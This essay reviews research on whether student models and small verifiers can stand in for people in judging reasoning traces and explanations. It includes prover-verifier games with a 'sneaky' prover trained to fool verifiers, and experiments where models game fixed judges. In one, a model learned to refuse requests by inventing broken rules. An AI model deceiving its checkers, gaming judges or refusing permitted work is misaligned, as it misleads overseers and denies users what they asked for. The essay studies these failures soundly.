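The second method follows a theory of human teaching by Shafto and colleagues, in which a learner works out how likely each concept $c$ is after seeing an example $e$, and a teacher prefers examples that make the right concept likely:

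$$P_{\text{student}}(c \mid e) \propto P(e \mid c)\,P(c), \qquad P_{\text{teacher}}(e \mid c) \propto P_{\text{student}}(c \mid e)^{\alpha}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher prefers the best examples. Suppose there are two equally likely concepts, "red" and "red with a border", and two pictures, a plain red square and a red square with a border. A random example of "red" is equally likely to be either picture, while an example of "red with a border" always has the border. A student that sees the bordered square should therefore give "red" a probability of one third, while a student that sees the plain square can be certain the concept is "red". So a teacher who wants to convey "red" should prefer the plain square, as a sensible human teacher would. The teacher will choose it 75% of the time if $\alpha = 1$ and more often if $\alpha$ is higher.

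The main experiment used pictures that varied in size, colour, shape and border, and each concept fixed between one and three of these properties. The teacher could show two pictures. The intuitive choice is a pair that shares only the properties that matter. For the concept "red", this could be a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. Teachers chose such pairs 87% of the time when they were trained after their students, and never when they were trained jointly with them. Random selection produced such pairs 36% of the time.

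The results were similar for groups of animals. A sensible way to teach "ape" is to show two very different apes, so that the learner doesn't settle on a narrower group. Sequentially trained teachers always chose examples this way, while jointly trained ones did so at most 20% of the time, less often than random choice would.

In a further task, the student had to find the edges of a hidden rectangle from two points. It succeeded whether the two networks were trained jointly or sequentially. The sequentially trained teacher gave points near opposite corners, but Milli and colleagues could find no clear relation between the jointly trained teacher's points and the rectangle. So a student's score alone isn't enough to tell whether its lessons make sense to people. The lessons became clearer only when the student stayed fixed while the teacher trained. Starting with a student that already knew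 how to learn from true examples didn't help if both networks were then trained together.

Milli and colleagues then tested the sequentially trained teacher's examples on people. In the picture task, 40 people saw its examples and another 40 saw random ones. Both groups then sorted new pictures, where guessing would get 50% right. People who saw the teacher's examples got 76% right, and those who saw random ones got 71%.

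In the harder task, each concept was about the lengths of lines and had two typical lengths. Participants saw two example lines, then judged five more. A concept counted as learned only if they judged all five correctly. The 30 people who saw the teacher's examples learned 18% of the concepts on average, compared with 8% for the 30 who saw random examples. The best person in the first group learned 70%, and the best in the second learned 20%.

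Examples chosen to suit a student network therefore helped people too, and both differences were statistically significant. But people still learned less than the network did. Milli and colleagues think this was because people had different expectations. Many participants seem to have assumed that each concept had a single typical length, so after seeing a short line and a long one they accepted everything in between. In the picture task, they paid too much attention to colour. The network avoided these mistakes because it was trained on concepts of exactly the right form. Telling people that there were two typical lengths might have closed much of the gap.

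Nobody showed people the jointly trained teacher's examples. It seems very likely that people would have done badly with them, especially if the teacher conveyed "red" with pictures of blue things, and that would have been a clear false positive. People were given only good lessons or random ones, so the experiment compares good lessons with coded ones only for networks.

Even when the teacher is fixed, selecting concepts by how well a student learns them can cause a milder version of the problem. If a researcher tries thousands of concepts on one student and keeps the few it learns best, some will have been selected because of that student's quirks. Testing the selected concepts on a second, unrelated student would catch some of these.

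### When teacher and student see the material differently

The misunderstanding about line lengths suggests that a lesson works better when teacher and learner organise the material in the same way. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied this directly in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, using a simple game in which they varied how much the teacher knew and how similarly teacher and student saw the items.

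The items sit on a grid and belong to hidden categories. Each category is a quarter of the grid in one version and a column in another. The teacher reveals the label of the item nearest each category's centre, and the student has to label the rest. In the simulations, the student gives every other item the label of the nearest one the teacher labelled.

To make the teacher and student see the items differently, the researchers shuffled some items on one grid. An item in the middle of a category on the teacher's grid is then a reasonable choice for the teacher, but it may lie at the edge of a different category on the student's grid, so its label misleads the student about the items around it. The researchers call the match between the two grids representational alignment. They separately varied the teacher's knowledge by giving the teacher some wrong labels.

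In the simulations, when teachers had the same error rate, students did better with a more closely aligned teacher, unless the error rate was too high. Some teachers who made many mistakes but saw the items the way their students did were better than accurate teachers who saw them differently. The ranking of teachers was almost the same for quarters and columns (a correlation of 0.994).

The researchers then had 480 people take the student's place, 20 in each of 24 conditions. Half the conditions used blank cells and half used stick-figure dinosaurs, arranged by features such as neck length. People generally labelled more items correctly when the teacher was better aligned with them. The pattern was less regular when the categories were columns, where the correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.86 for dinosaurs ($p = 0.027$) and 0.59 for blank cells ($p = 0.221$). Each correlation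 was calculated from six levels of alignment, so the second could easily be due to chance.

Sucholutsky and colleagues also report a trade-off for people. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 led to about the same accuracy as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. But every teacher in the human experiment was free of errors. The researchers simulated the errors afterwards by changing some of the correct answers and marking people's responses again. If a person gets a share $a$ of the items right, there are $K$ categories, and the researchers change a share $e$ of the answers at random, the new score will on average be

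$$a' = a(1-e) + \frac{(1-a)\,e}{K-1}$$

With four categories and 40% of the answers changed, a score of 90% becomes about 55%. The trade-off therefore comes from alignment's effect on people's scores and this arithmetic. It doesn't show how people react to a teacher who is sometimes wrong. In real life, they might notice inconsistent labels and stop trusting the teacher.

The experiment also directly compares a simulated student with people on a small scale, and the simulated student wasn't a very good model of people when the categories were columns. People seemed to find columns an unlikely way to divide a grid, and several filled it in with repeating, tile-like patterns instead of copying the nearest label. The simulated student wasn't built with that expectation. Milli and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch, and in both cases the networks or simulations performed better or more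 regularly than people because they had the right assumptions built in.

In further simulations, a teacher taught a whole class. The teacher knew how each student saw the items, tried 100 sets of examples on simulated copies of the students, and used the set with the best average result. This method worked well for a single student, but the average result fell quickly as the class grew, because students who saw the items differently needed different examples. It then levelled off.

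When a researcher picks lessons to suit a student network and then gives them to people, how well the lessons carry over should depend on how similarly the network and the people represent the material. To choose a better proxy, a researcher could ask people which chess positions or proofs seem alike, which is much quicker than teaching them, and then pick the student network whose internal representations agree best with their answers. If the results of well-matched networks predicted human learning better than those of poorly matched ones, that would be good evidence for the proxy claim. Sucholutsky and colleagues didn't test this.

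However, more alignment can make a student worse if its own features already suit the task better than its teacher's. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) describes a robot-control experiment in which researchers trained four students to match the internal features of the same vision network, DINOv2. The paper scores how well a network's features group together situations that call for similar movements. The two students that had scored lower than DINOv2 before the training got better at their tasks, and the two that had scored higher got worse. In this experiment, alignment means training a student to copy the teacher's features, whereas in the grid game it means a match that already exists.

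### Using what was learned somewhere new

Most of these experiments test learners on new cases of the same kind as the lesson. People often want an explanation to help with other kinds of cases too, and on harder tests of transfer they can behave quite differently from models. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) compares four models with people from an earlier study by Edmonds and colleagues. Learners must discover, by trial and error, several solutions that depend on a hidden causal structure. People who had already learned the structure in one environment needed fewer attempts to find their first solution in a new one. None of the four models clearly needed fewer attempts to find the first solution. Those that benefited at all did so only after finding one solution in the new environment.

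A researcher who scored only the first solution would conclude that the models had learned nothing from the earlier environment, a false negative for something that people learned immediately. Also scoring the later solutions would change that conclusion for some of the models.

The number of examples may also affect people and networks differently. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that taught children and image-recognition networks the same categories with one, three or six labelled examples. The children learned categories based on shape or pattern more accurately than ones based on size. They had particular trouble with size when the examples didn't line up clearly, and extra labelled examples weren't enough to overcome it. A network could stand in for these children only if it also learned size categories less accurately, even with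 more data. Engineers usually want to remove such weaknesses, and can often do so by adding examples. So a researcher who keeps training a student network until it passes may remove the difficulty that would have predicted the children's.

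## Reasoning traces used by student models and rated by people

Chess positions and labelled pictures suit networks better than people, who usually want an argument in words. Reasoning traces allow a closer comparison because student models and people can use the same text. If distillability predicts what people can understand, the traces that teach student models best should also be the easiest for people to follow.

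### Traces that train well and read badly

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found nearly the opposite. They used questions about events that overlap in time. One question lists ten facts about a man's life and asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, because he worked at the university from 1965 to 1966 and at the museum from 1964 to 1975.

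They fine-tuned four students, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of trace. A correct answer always followed the trace.

- **R1 traces** are the full working of DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model.
- **Summaries** are versions of the R1 traces that GPT-4o-mini shortened to under 100 words.
- **Explanations** are accounts that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's trace and answer.
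- **Rule-generated traces** come from a program. Each one names the time relation in the question (here, "during") and quotes the fact that answers it, so it is always correct.

They also recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person read five questions with answers and traces, then gave ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results, which also appear in a second paper on the same experiment, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025).

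| What people rated | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

(Both papers call these figures medians, but they are probably averages, since medians of whole-number ratings wouldn't come out at values like 3.48.)

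People rated the R1 traces lowest on every question, yet all the students except Qwen3-8B were most accurate after training on them. The rule-generated traces got the best ratings on nearly every question and produced the least accurate students. The smallest of the four students, with 1 billion parameters, gained the most from R1's traces, even though small students in other experiments learned less from long traces than from short ones.

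For these four kinds of text, a student model's success would have been a misleading guide to what people find clear. But four is a small sample, and the texts differ greatly in length. The rule-generated traces run to about 45 tokens, while R1 often writes at length about simple questions. People only have to compare dates to answer these questions, so they have little use for a long discussion, and the low ratings may reflect impatience as much as confusion. People might well prefer the long version for a difficult proof.

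All four kinds of trace also teach the same skill, so the experiment compares ways of writing down knowledge, whereas the proxy claim is about which knowledge people can acquire.

### Training on wrong and irrelevant traces

In a separate part of the same study, Bhambri and colleagues tested whether traces have to be correct to be useful for training. They made versions of the rule-generated traces with the wrong relation and the wrong fact, but kept the correct final answers. They used the overlapping-events questions (CoTemp), real search queries (MARCO) and simple reading puzzles (bAbI). The table shows the students' accuracy.

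| Student and questions | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

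Students trained on incorrect traces did better than those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. This is less surprising given the first column, where students did better with no traces than with correct ones in five of the seven cases. In the first row, the student trained on correct traces named the right time relation in only 47% of its own traces. If it had learned to rely on that step, its mistakes there would often have led to wrong answers. Relying on incorrect traces would not help a student trained on them, and that student's accuracy on CoTemp stayed within four points of training on answers alone.

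Errors also do little harm in longer traces. For *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), Yu, Liang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. They trained some students on the 22,222 solutions with correct answers and others on the 25,778 with wrong ones. On maths tests, the students trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. One student's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6% on the problems whose wrong solutions it had studied, compared with 36.4% for a student trained on correct solutions.

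Yu and colleagues conclude that student models mainly learn habits from long traces, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a derivation going. In support of this, the students improved on new problems even when they trained only on problems they could already solve. A solution with one arithmetic slip still shows these habits. The wrong solutions probably also came more often from harder problems, which may have made up for some of the errors.

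A person could also learn from a solution with a slip in it, so this isn't clearly a difference between models and people. But it does change what a student model's improvement means. The student may improve a lot just by picking up the habit of working step by step, without learning any mathematics that was new to it. Anyone who has studied maths at school already knows to work that way, so the student's improvement is then a poor measure of how much the trace contains that a person would want to learn.

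Traces can also suit a student model for reasons that have little to do with whether people understand them. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers can train students better than correct solutions written by humans. The paper attributes this to the model's text being closer to what the student would write anyway. Paraphrasing the human solutions to sound more like a model made them better for training, though it presumably didn't make them clearer to people.

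In the most extreme version of these experiments, the traces come from different problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each square the algorithm examined, along with its estimated distances. For some networks, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze came with its correct path but a trace from a different maze.

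A network trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for one trained with the correct traces and 83.3% for one trained with swapped traces. When the networks were trained on another set of mazes, the one with swapped traces did better than the one with correct traces on all five kinds of test maze. On one cave-like kind, it solved 95.4%, compared with 62.1%. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the traces, then recovered as they swapped more. They suggest that it matters more for the traces to be consistent than meaningful.

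A person solving a maze would get no help from the search record of a different maze. Taking the network's success as a sign that its traces explain the solutions would be a clear false positive.

However, the effect seems to depend on the task. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tried the same swap with artificial school maths problems, in which a program can check every step. On problems no longer than those in training, networks with swapped traces still got 82% right, compared with 100% for a network with the right ones. But most of these problems were short:

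| Steps needed | Right traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (longest in training) | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the swapped traces were almost useless on long problems. The network can presumably solve short problems without using its trace. These results are somewhat encouraging for the proxy claim, because students needed traces that made sense on difficult material, which is where people are most likely to want a proxy.

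A student trained on correct traces can still write invalid ones. On the longest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from the network trained on correct traces came after an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had no errors of arithmetic or form and only combined the wrong quantities, which a person skimming for mistakes could easily miss.

### Giving one model's trace to another

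A model can also use a trace without training on it, by reading it before answering. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* with five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main task was to calculate a clinical value, such as a risk score, from a patient's notes. They used a separate model to remove any explicit statement of the answer from one model's trace, then inserted that trace in place of another model's own reasoning.

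Without any reasoning, pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time. When they shared a trace, agreement rose to as much as 66%. Average accuracy rose much less, from 29% without reasoning to between 37% and 39% with traces from the three largest models, and it fell to 23% or 24% with traces from the two smallest. Much of the extra agreement therefore came from models making the same mistake, and a trace that misled every model in the same way would get a perfect score for agreement.

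Pal and colleagues then asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate traces from four sources. Two sources were single models. In the other two, a pair of models proposed each next sentence and a third model chose the one it could predict best. Traces that produced more agreement among models generally got higher ratings for clarity and ease of following. Agreement also matched the ratings better than accuracy did.

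This is the opposite of Bhambri and colleagues' result, but the evidence is weak. If agreement and the ratings were unrelated, their rankings of four items would still match perfectly one time in 24. The participants judged the traces but didn't use them, because many lacked the medical knowledge to do so. Pal and colleagues advise caution because only four items were ranked, and add that models may share a bias towards explanations that wouldn't work for people.

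Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer on a much larger scale, with 84,396 traces from 12 models. Transfer utility is how often small models reach the right answer from unfinished traces, averaged over all cut-off points.

In an invented example with only four cut-off points, a small model gets 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% right as it sees more of one model's traces, so those traces score the average, 60%. With another model's traces it gets 20%, 20%, 20% and 90% right, so they score 37.5%, although the complete traces are equally useful. The measure favours traces that help the small model before they are complete. It could also favour traces that state the answer early, but the ranking of the 12 models changed little when Roytburg and colleagues ignored everything after the answer first appeared.

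The ranking by transfer utility hardly depended on which small model read the traces. The two main readers' rankings correlated at 0.90, and those of a third, somewhat stronger reader correlated with theirs at 0.80 to 0.96. Rankings from competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles also agreed well (0.81 on average). Transfer utility correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.39), so it can't simply be a measure of ability.

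Roytburg and colleagues also planted errors in some traces and asked a small model to find the faulty ones. On maths problems, the small model's alarms were more often justified when the traces came from models with higher transfer utility. The rank correlation was 0.90, and 0.84 after adjusting for length. On science questions, the relationship disappeared after the same adjustment, which the researchers attribute to the small models' lack of background knowledge. People without a science degree would probably have the same difficulty.

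Roytburg and colleagues tested no people, and list doing so as future work. The other two studies only hint at what such a test would find. DeepSeek R1 ranks third of 12 in transfer utility, but Bhambri and colleagues' participants gave its traces the worst ratings. GPT-OSS-20B ranks ninth, and its traces were also among the least popular with Pal and colleagues' participants. Pal and colleagues' study is closer to Roytburg and colleagues' comparison because the alternatives came from other models. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, the alternatives were shorter texts, some of them based on R1's own traces.

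Engineers can also train a model to write traces that others can use. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to write reasoning that several other models can follow. Its traces kept a high legibility score, while training for correct answers alone lowered the score by 2.1 points. But the scores came from a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, so they may only confirm that models find such traces easy to read. (Prover–verifier training, which aims at solutions that a weaker model can check, has had tests with people.)

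### What people think of explanations written by students

People can also judge the text that students write after distillation. Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, trained students of 220 and 770 million parameters to answer common-sense questions and explain their answers. The teacher was a model with 13 billion parameters. They compared three ways of training:

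- In multitask training, the student learns to give both answers and explanations.
- In counterfactual training, it learns to answer correctly, but also to answer wrongly when it receives a misleading explanation.
- The third method combines the two. Hendriks and colleagues also tried it with better explanations, which the teacher had criticised and rewritten before the student saw them.

Each of 117 people rated 12 explanations for qualities such as plausibility and completeness. The table compares each student model with the one that had only counterfactual training.

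| Training | Accuracy, smaller student (points) | Accuracy, larger student (points) | Average rating (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | +12.7 | +6.2 | +0.14 |
| Combined | +7.9 | +6.5 | +0.11 |
| Combined, rewritten explanations | +10.3 | +4.3 | +0.28 |

Counterfactual training alone gave both the lowest accuracy and the lowest ratings. However, the two measures diverged for the rewritten explanations, which improved the ratings but lowered the larger student's accuracy by 2.2 points. The smaller student's accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but this could be due to chance. Longer explanations didn't get higher or lower ratings, which suggests that length alone may not account for people's dislike of R1's traces.

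All the differences in ratings are small. People also saw explanations only for questions that the student had answered correctly, so writing equally convincing explanations for wrong answers would not have lowered a student's ratings, even though it would have made the student more likely to mislead people who relied on it.

### Why the results conflict

These studies disagree partly because models and people had to do different things with the traces. A student model trains on thousands of traces, then has to solve new problems without them. It mostly learns what the traces have in common, so a mistake in one trace matters little, and on some tasks even irrelevant traces can help.

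When a model reads a single trace and then answers the same problem, the trace's content matters, and a thorough trace is more likely to supply a step the model would have missed. Transfer utility rises with length (a correlation of 0.68), perhaps because repetition doesn't hinder a model. People who rate a trace have usually read it once, quickly, and repetition makes it unpleasant to read. R1's long traces can therefore be good for training and good for a small model to read, but unpopular with people.

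Ratings don't show whether people would learn from the traces or use them well. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to use R1's traces to judge its answers. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, so few participants could solve them unaided. Each group had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

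| What people saw with the answer | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

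R1's traces again got the worst ratings, but people who read them judged the answers as accurately as any other group. Compared with people who saw no explanation, they accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. These results don't quite support Palod and colleagues' argument that traces merely persuade people to accept answers, right or wrong. But with about 200 judgements per group, the overall accuracy gain of 6.6 points could easily be chance.

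The ratings were misleading among people who saw R1's traces. Their judgements were correct 55.8% of the time when they called a trace helpful and 66.7% of the time when they called it unhelpful. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called the trace helpful, and they seem to have trusted those traces too much.

Ratings, at least those that models give, also seem to be a poor guide to what teaches people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that people learning a problem-solving strategy did no better with explanations that language-model judges had rated highly than when they worked the strategy out alone. Brief expert explanations limited to the main rule did help people who had started out well. The paper calls these comparisons exploratory, but they fit the planning experiments in which people did better with two sentences than with a flowchart. They also suggest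 that the short traces in Bhambri and colleagues' study might have taught people more than R1's, though nobody has tested this.

A reader can follow every line of a trace and still not know how the model reached its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences begin by suggesting that the model may have made an error. The first had no effect on the outcome, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models identified the important steps from the text better than a simple baseline did, but scored well below the maximum that the noisy measurements allowed. Extra training improved their scores a lot on traces that led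 to wrong answers, but only a little on traces that led to right ones.

Du and colleagues didn't test people, but *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a similar test with human participants. Participants saw part of a trace and had to say which of four earlier steps, if removed, would have changed a later one. There were 50 such questions, with bonuses for high scores. Pal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people misinterpret these texts. If so, even a clear, well-rated trace would be a poor basis for predicting what the model will do when the problem changes.

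## Solutions checked by small models and by people

Reasoning traces are often hard to read because training usually rewards only the final answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, then asked people to check them too. As training went on, the small model and the people both got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This is the best evidence so far that a small model can stand in for people when checking an argument, but it doesn't test whether one can stand in for people learning to use what an AI knows.

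### What happens when only the answer counts

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family, school maths problems from GSM8K, and 100,000 similar problems written by ChatGPT. They first trained a model by rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right.

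In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people had 45 seconds to check each solution. They were slower and made nearly twice as many errors on this model's solutions as on those it wrote before the training. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

Length could explain part of this, because someone with 45 seconds may not finish reading a solution that works through every step three times. Kirchner and colleagues didn't compare solutions of equal length, so we can't tell how much of the problem was length and how much was confusing reasoning.

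### How the game works

In a prover–verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weak one (the verifier) scores them. Let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution to problem $x$, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score for a solution $z$, from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance. Ideally the pair would meet two conditions:

$$\text{Completeness:}\quad \text{for all } x,\ \pi(x) \text{ is correct and } v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$$

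$$\text{Soundness:}\quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } \pi' \in \mathcal{H},\ \text{if } \pi'(x) \text{ is incorrect, then } v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$$

Completeness means the prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts all its solutions. Soundness means no prover in the same family of models, $\mathcal{H}$, can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. A useful verifier needs both, since it could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or avoid accepting wrong ones by rejecting everything.

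Real models meet these conditions only approximately. Kirchner and colleagues tried to get close to them by repeating the following steps:

1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem. The researchers compare the final answers with the known ones, and train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover on a separate set of problems, with a prompt that randomly gives it one of two roles. The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The "sneaky" role earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
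3. They add the new solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data.
4. They start the next round with fresh copies of both models, so only the data carries over.

The reward depends on $V'$, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of the prover's solutions to the same problem:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer doesn't suit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

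For example, if a solution scores 0.6 above the average, the helpful role gets a reward of 0.6 if the answer is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. The sneaky role gets the reverse. A solution that scores below average gets −1 whether its answer is right or wrong, so both roles have to write convincing solutions.

The deceptive solutions became subtler with each round. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A deceptive solution from the first round sets everything up correctly but gives 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

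### What hurried people could check

In the main human experiment, 75 paid contractors judged whether solutions were correct, without calculators or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model, the model trained only for correct answers, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each source, in random order, and never learned which judgements were right. After the researchers excluded four people who did no better than guessing, 15,983 judgements remained.

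People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues show these results in charts, without exact percentages. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and people could check its solutions about as well as the starting model's. So the game kept solutions legible while the model improved, but didn't make them clearer than they were at the start.

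The evidence about deceptive solutions is weaker because it comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute per solution. They still judged a fairly high share correctly, but the share fell in later rounds, as we would expect if errors that are harder for the verifier to spot are also harder for people. However, they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have done worse later because they were tired. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

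Even the main result doesn't establish the proxy claim. The verifier and the people both improved across a handful of training rounds, but the result doesn't show whether they misjudged the same solutions. A researcher would need to know that before using the verifier to decide which solutions people can safely check.

The problems were also easy enough that most adults could solve them with a little more time. The result may not hold for problems beyond people's ability, where a substitute for human checkers would be most valuable. The contractors didn't have to solve a new problem afterwards, so they may have learned nothing from the solutions.

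Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised game in which provers can write any solution. If the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold. This guarantee covers the verifier in the game, but not a person who later reads the solutions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people may make mistakes even when they carry out a prescribed check.

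### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy that a model gives up for clearer solutions a "legibility tax". According to OpenAI, training with the game improved accuracy about half as much as training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% with the game and 80% with training for correct answers alone. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

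The result also depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover, measured by the computing used to pretrain each one.

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improves and the verifier gets harder to fool |
| Equal | An accurate prover with poor legibility, and a verifier that doesn't get harder to fool |

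With the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeats an offer to define "some useful concepts" and then gives the answer as 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this small can't check the solutions. A verifier as large as the prover has a different weakness, because the prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They add that badly tuned settings could also explain both failures.

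Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers to deceive verifiers from different rounds. After the initial round, none could fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but some could fool one with a thousandth of it until the fourth round.

A researcher can choose the verifier's size but not the ability of the people it stands in for. If AI systems become far more capable than people, a verifier strong enough for training to work may also be able to check solutions that no person can.

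### Why the deceptive role matters

Without a deceptive role, a prover can earn a high score from the verifier in ways that don't help people. Kirchner and colleagues tested a version with no roles, in which the reward was just the verifier's score. They ran each round until the prover got fewer than 20% of the problems right, which shows that training for a high score can produce mostly wrong solutions. They then added the prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and repeated the process. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people showed no significant improvement over three rounds. This result comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that the deceptive role is what helped people.

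If the two roles write in different styles, the verifier can learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. This seems to have happened with another reward, which prioritised whether the answer was right or wrong, as the role required, over how convincing it was. With that reward, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training. With the main reward, it could do so easily in the first round but was close to guessing by the last.

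In later experiments, Wang (*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, 2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K problems. The reward was the approval of a fixed judge, which was never retrained to correct its mistakes. Before training, the model solved 33% of 200 new problems. The table gives results on the same problems after 150 training steps.

| Judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted, before → after | Correct answers after training |
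|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% |

When the model was rewarded for correct answers instead, it still solved 32% after the same number of steps, so training against the judge caused the large falls. They happened even though every judge in the table was larger than the model it judged. In a related run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that was right until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31, an error a person would catch by redoing the sum.

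Using several unrelated judges doesn't necessarily help. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts while restricting how much reasoning it could write out. The share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at only about 20%. A panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to agree, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. Since the errors weren't specific to one judge, they may simply have looked plausible and might have fooled people too, though Zhou didn't test this.

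When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9%. But this method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem itself, so it helps little with problems that are too hard for the judge.

Sometimes models clearly judge answers differently from people. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a smaller judge that reasoned before scoring. The Llama model learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that the request had supposedly broken, and declare the refusal appropriate. On a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, though someone who had asked for a story would be unlikely to prefer a refusal.

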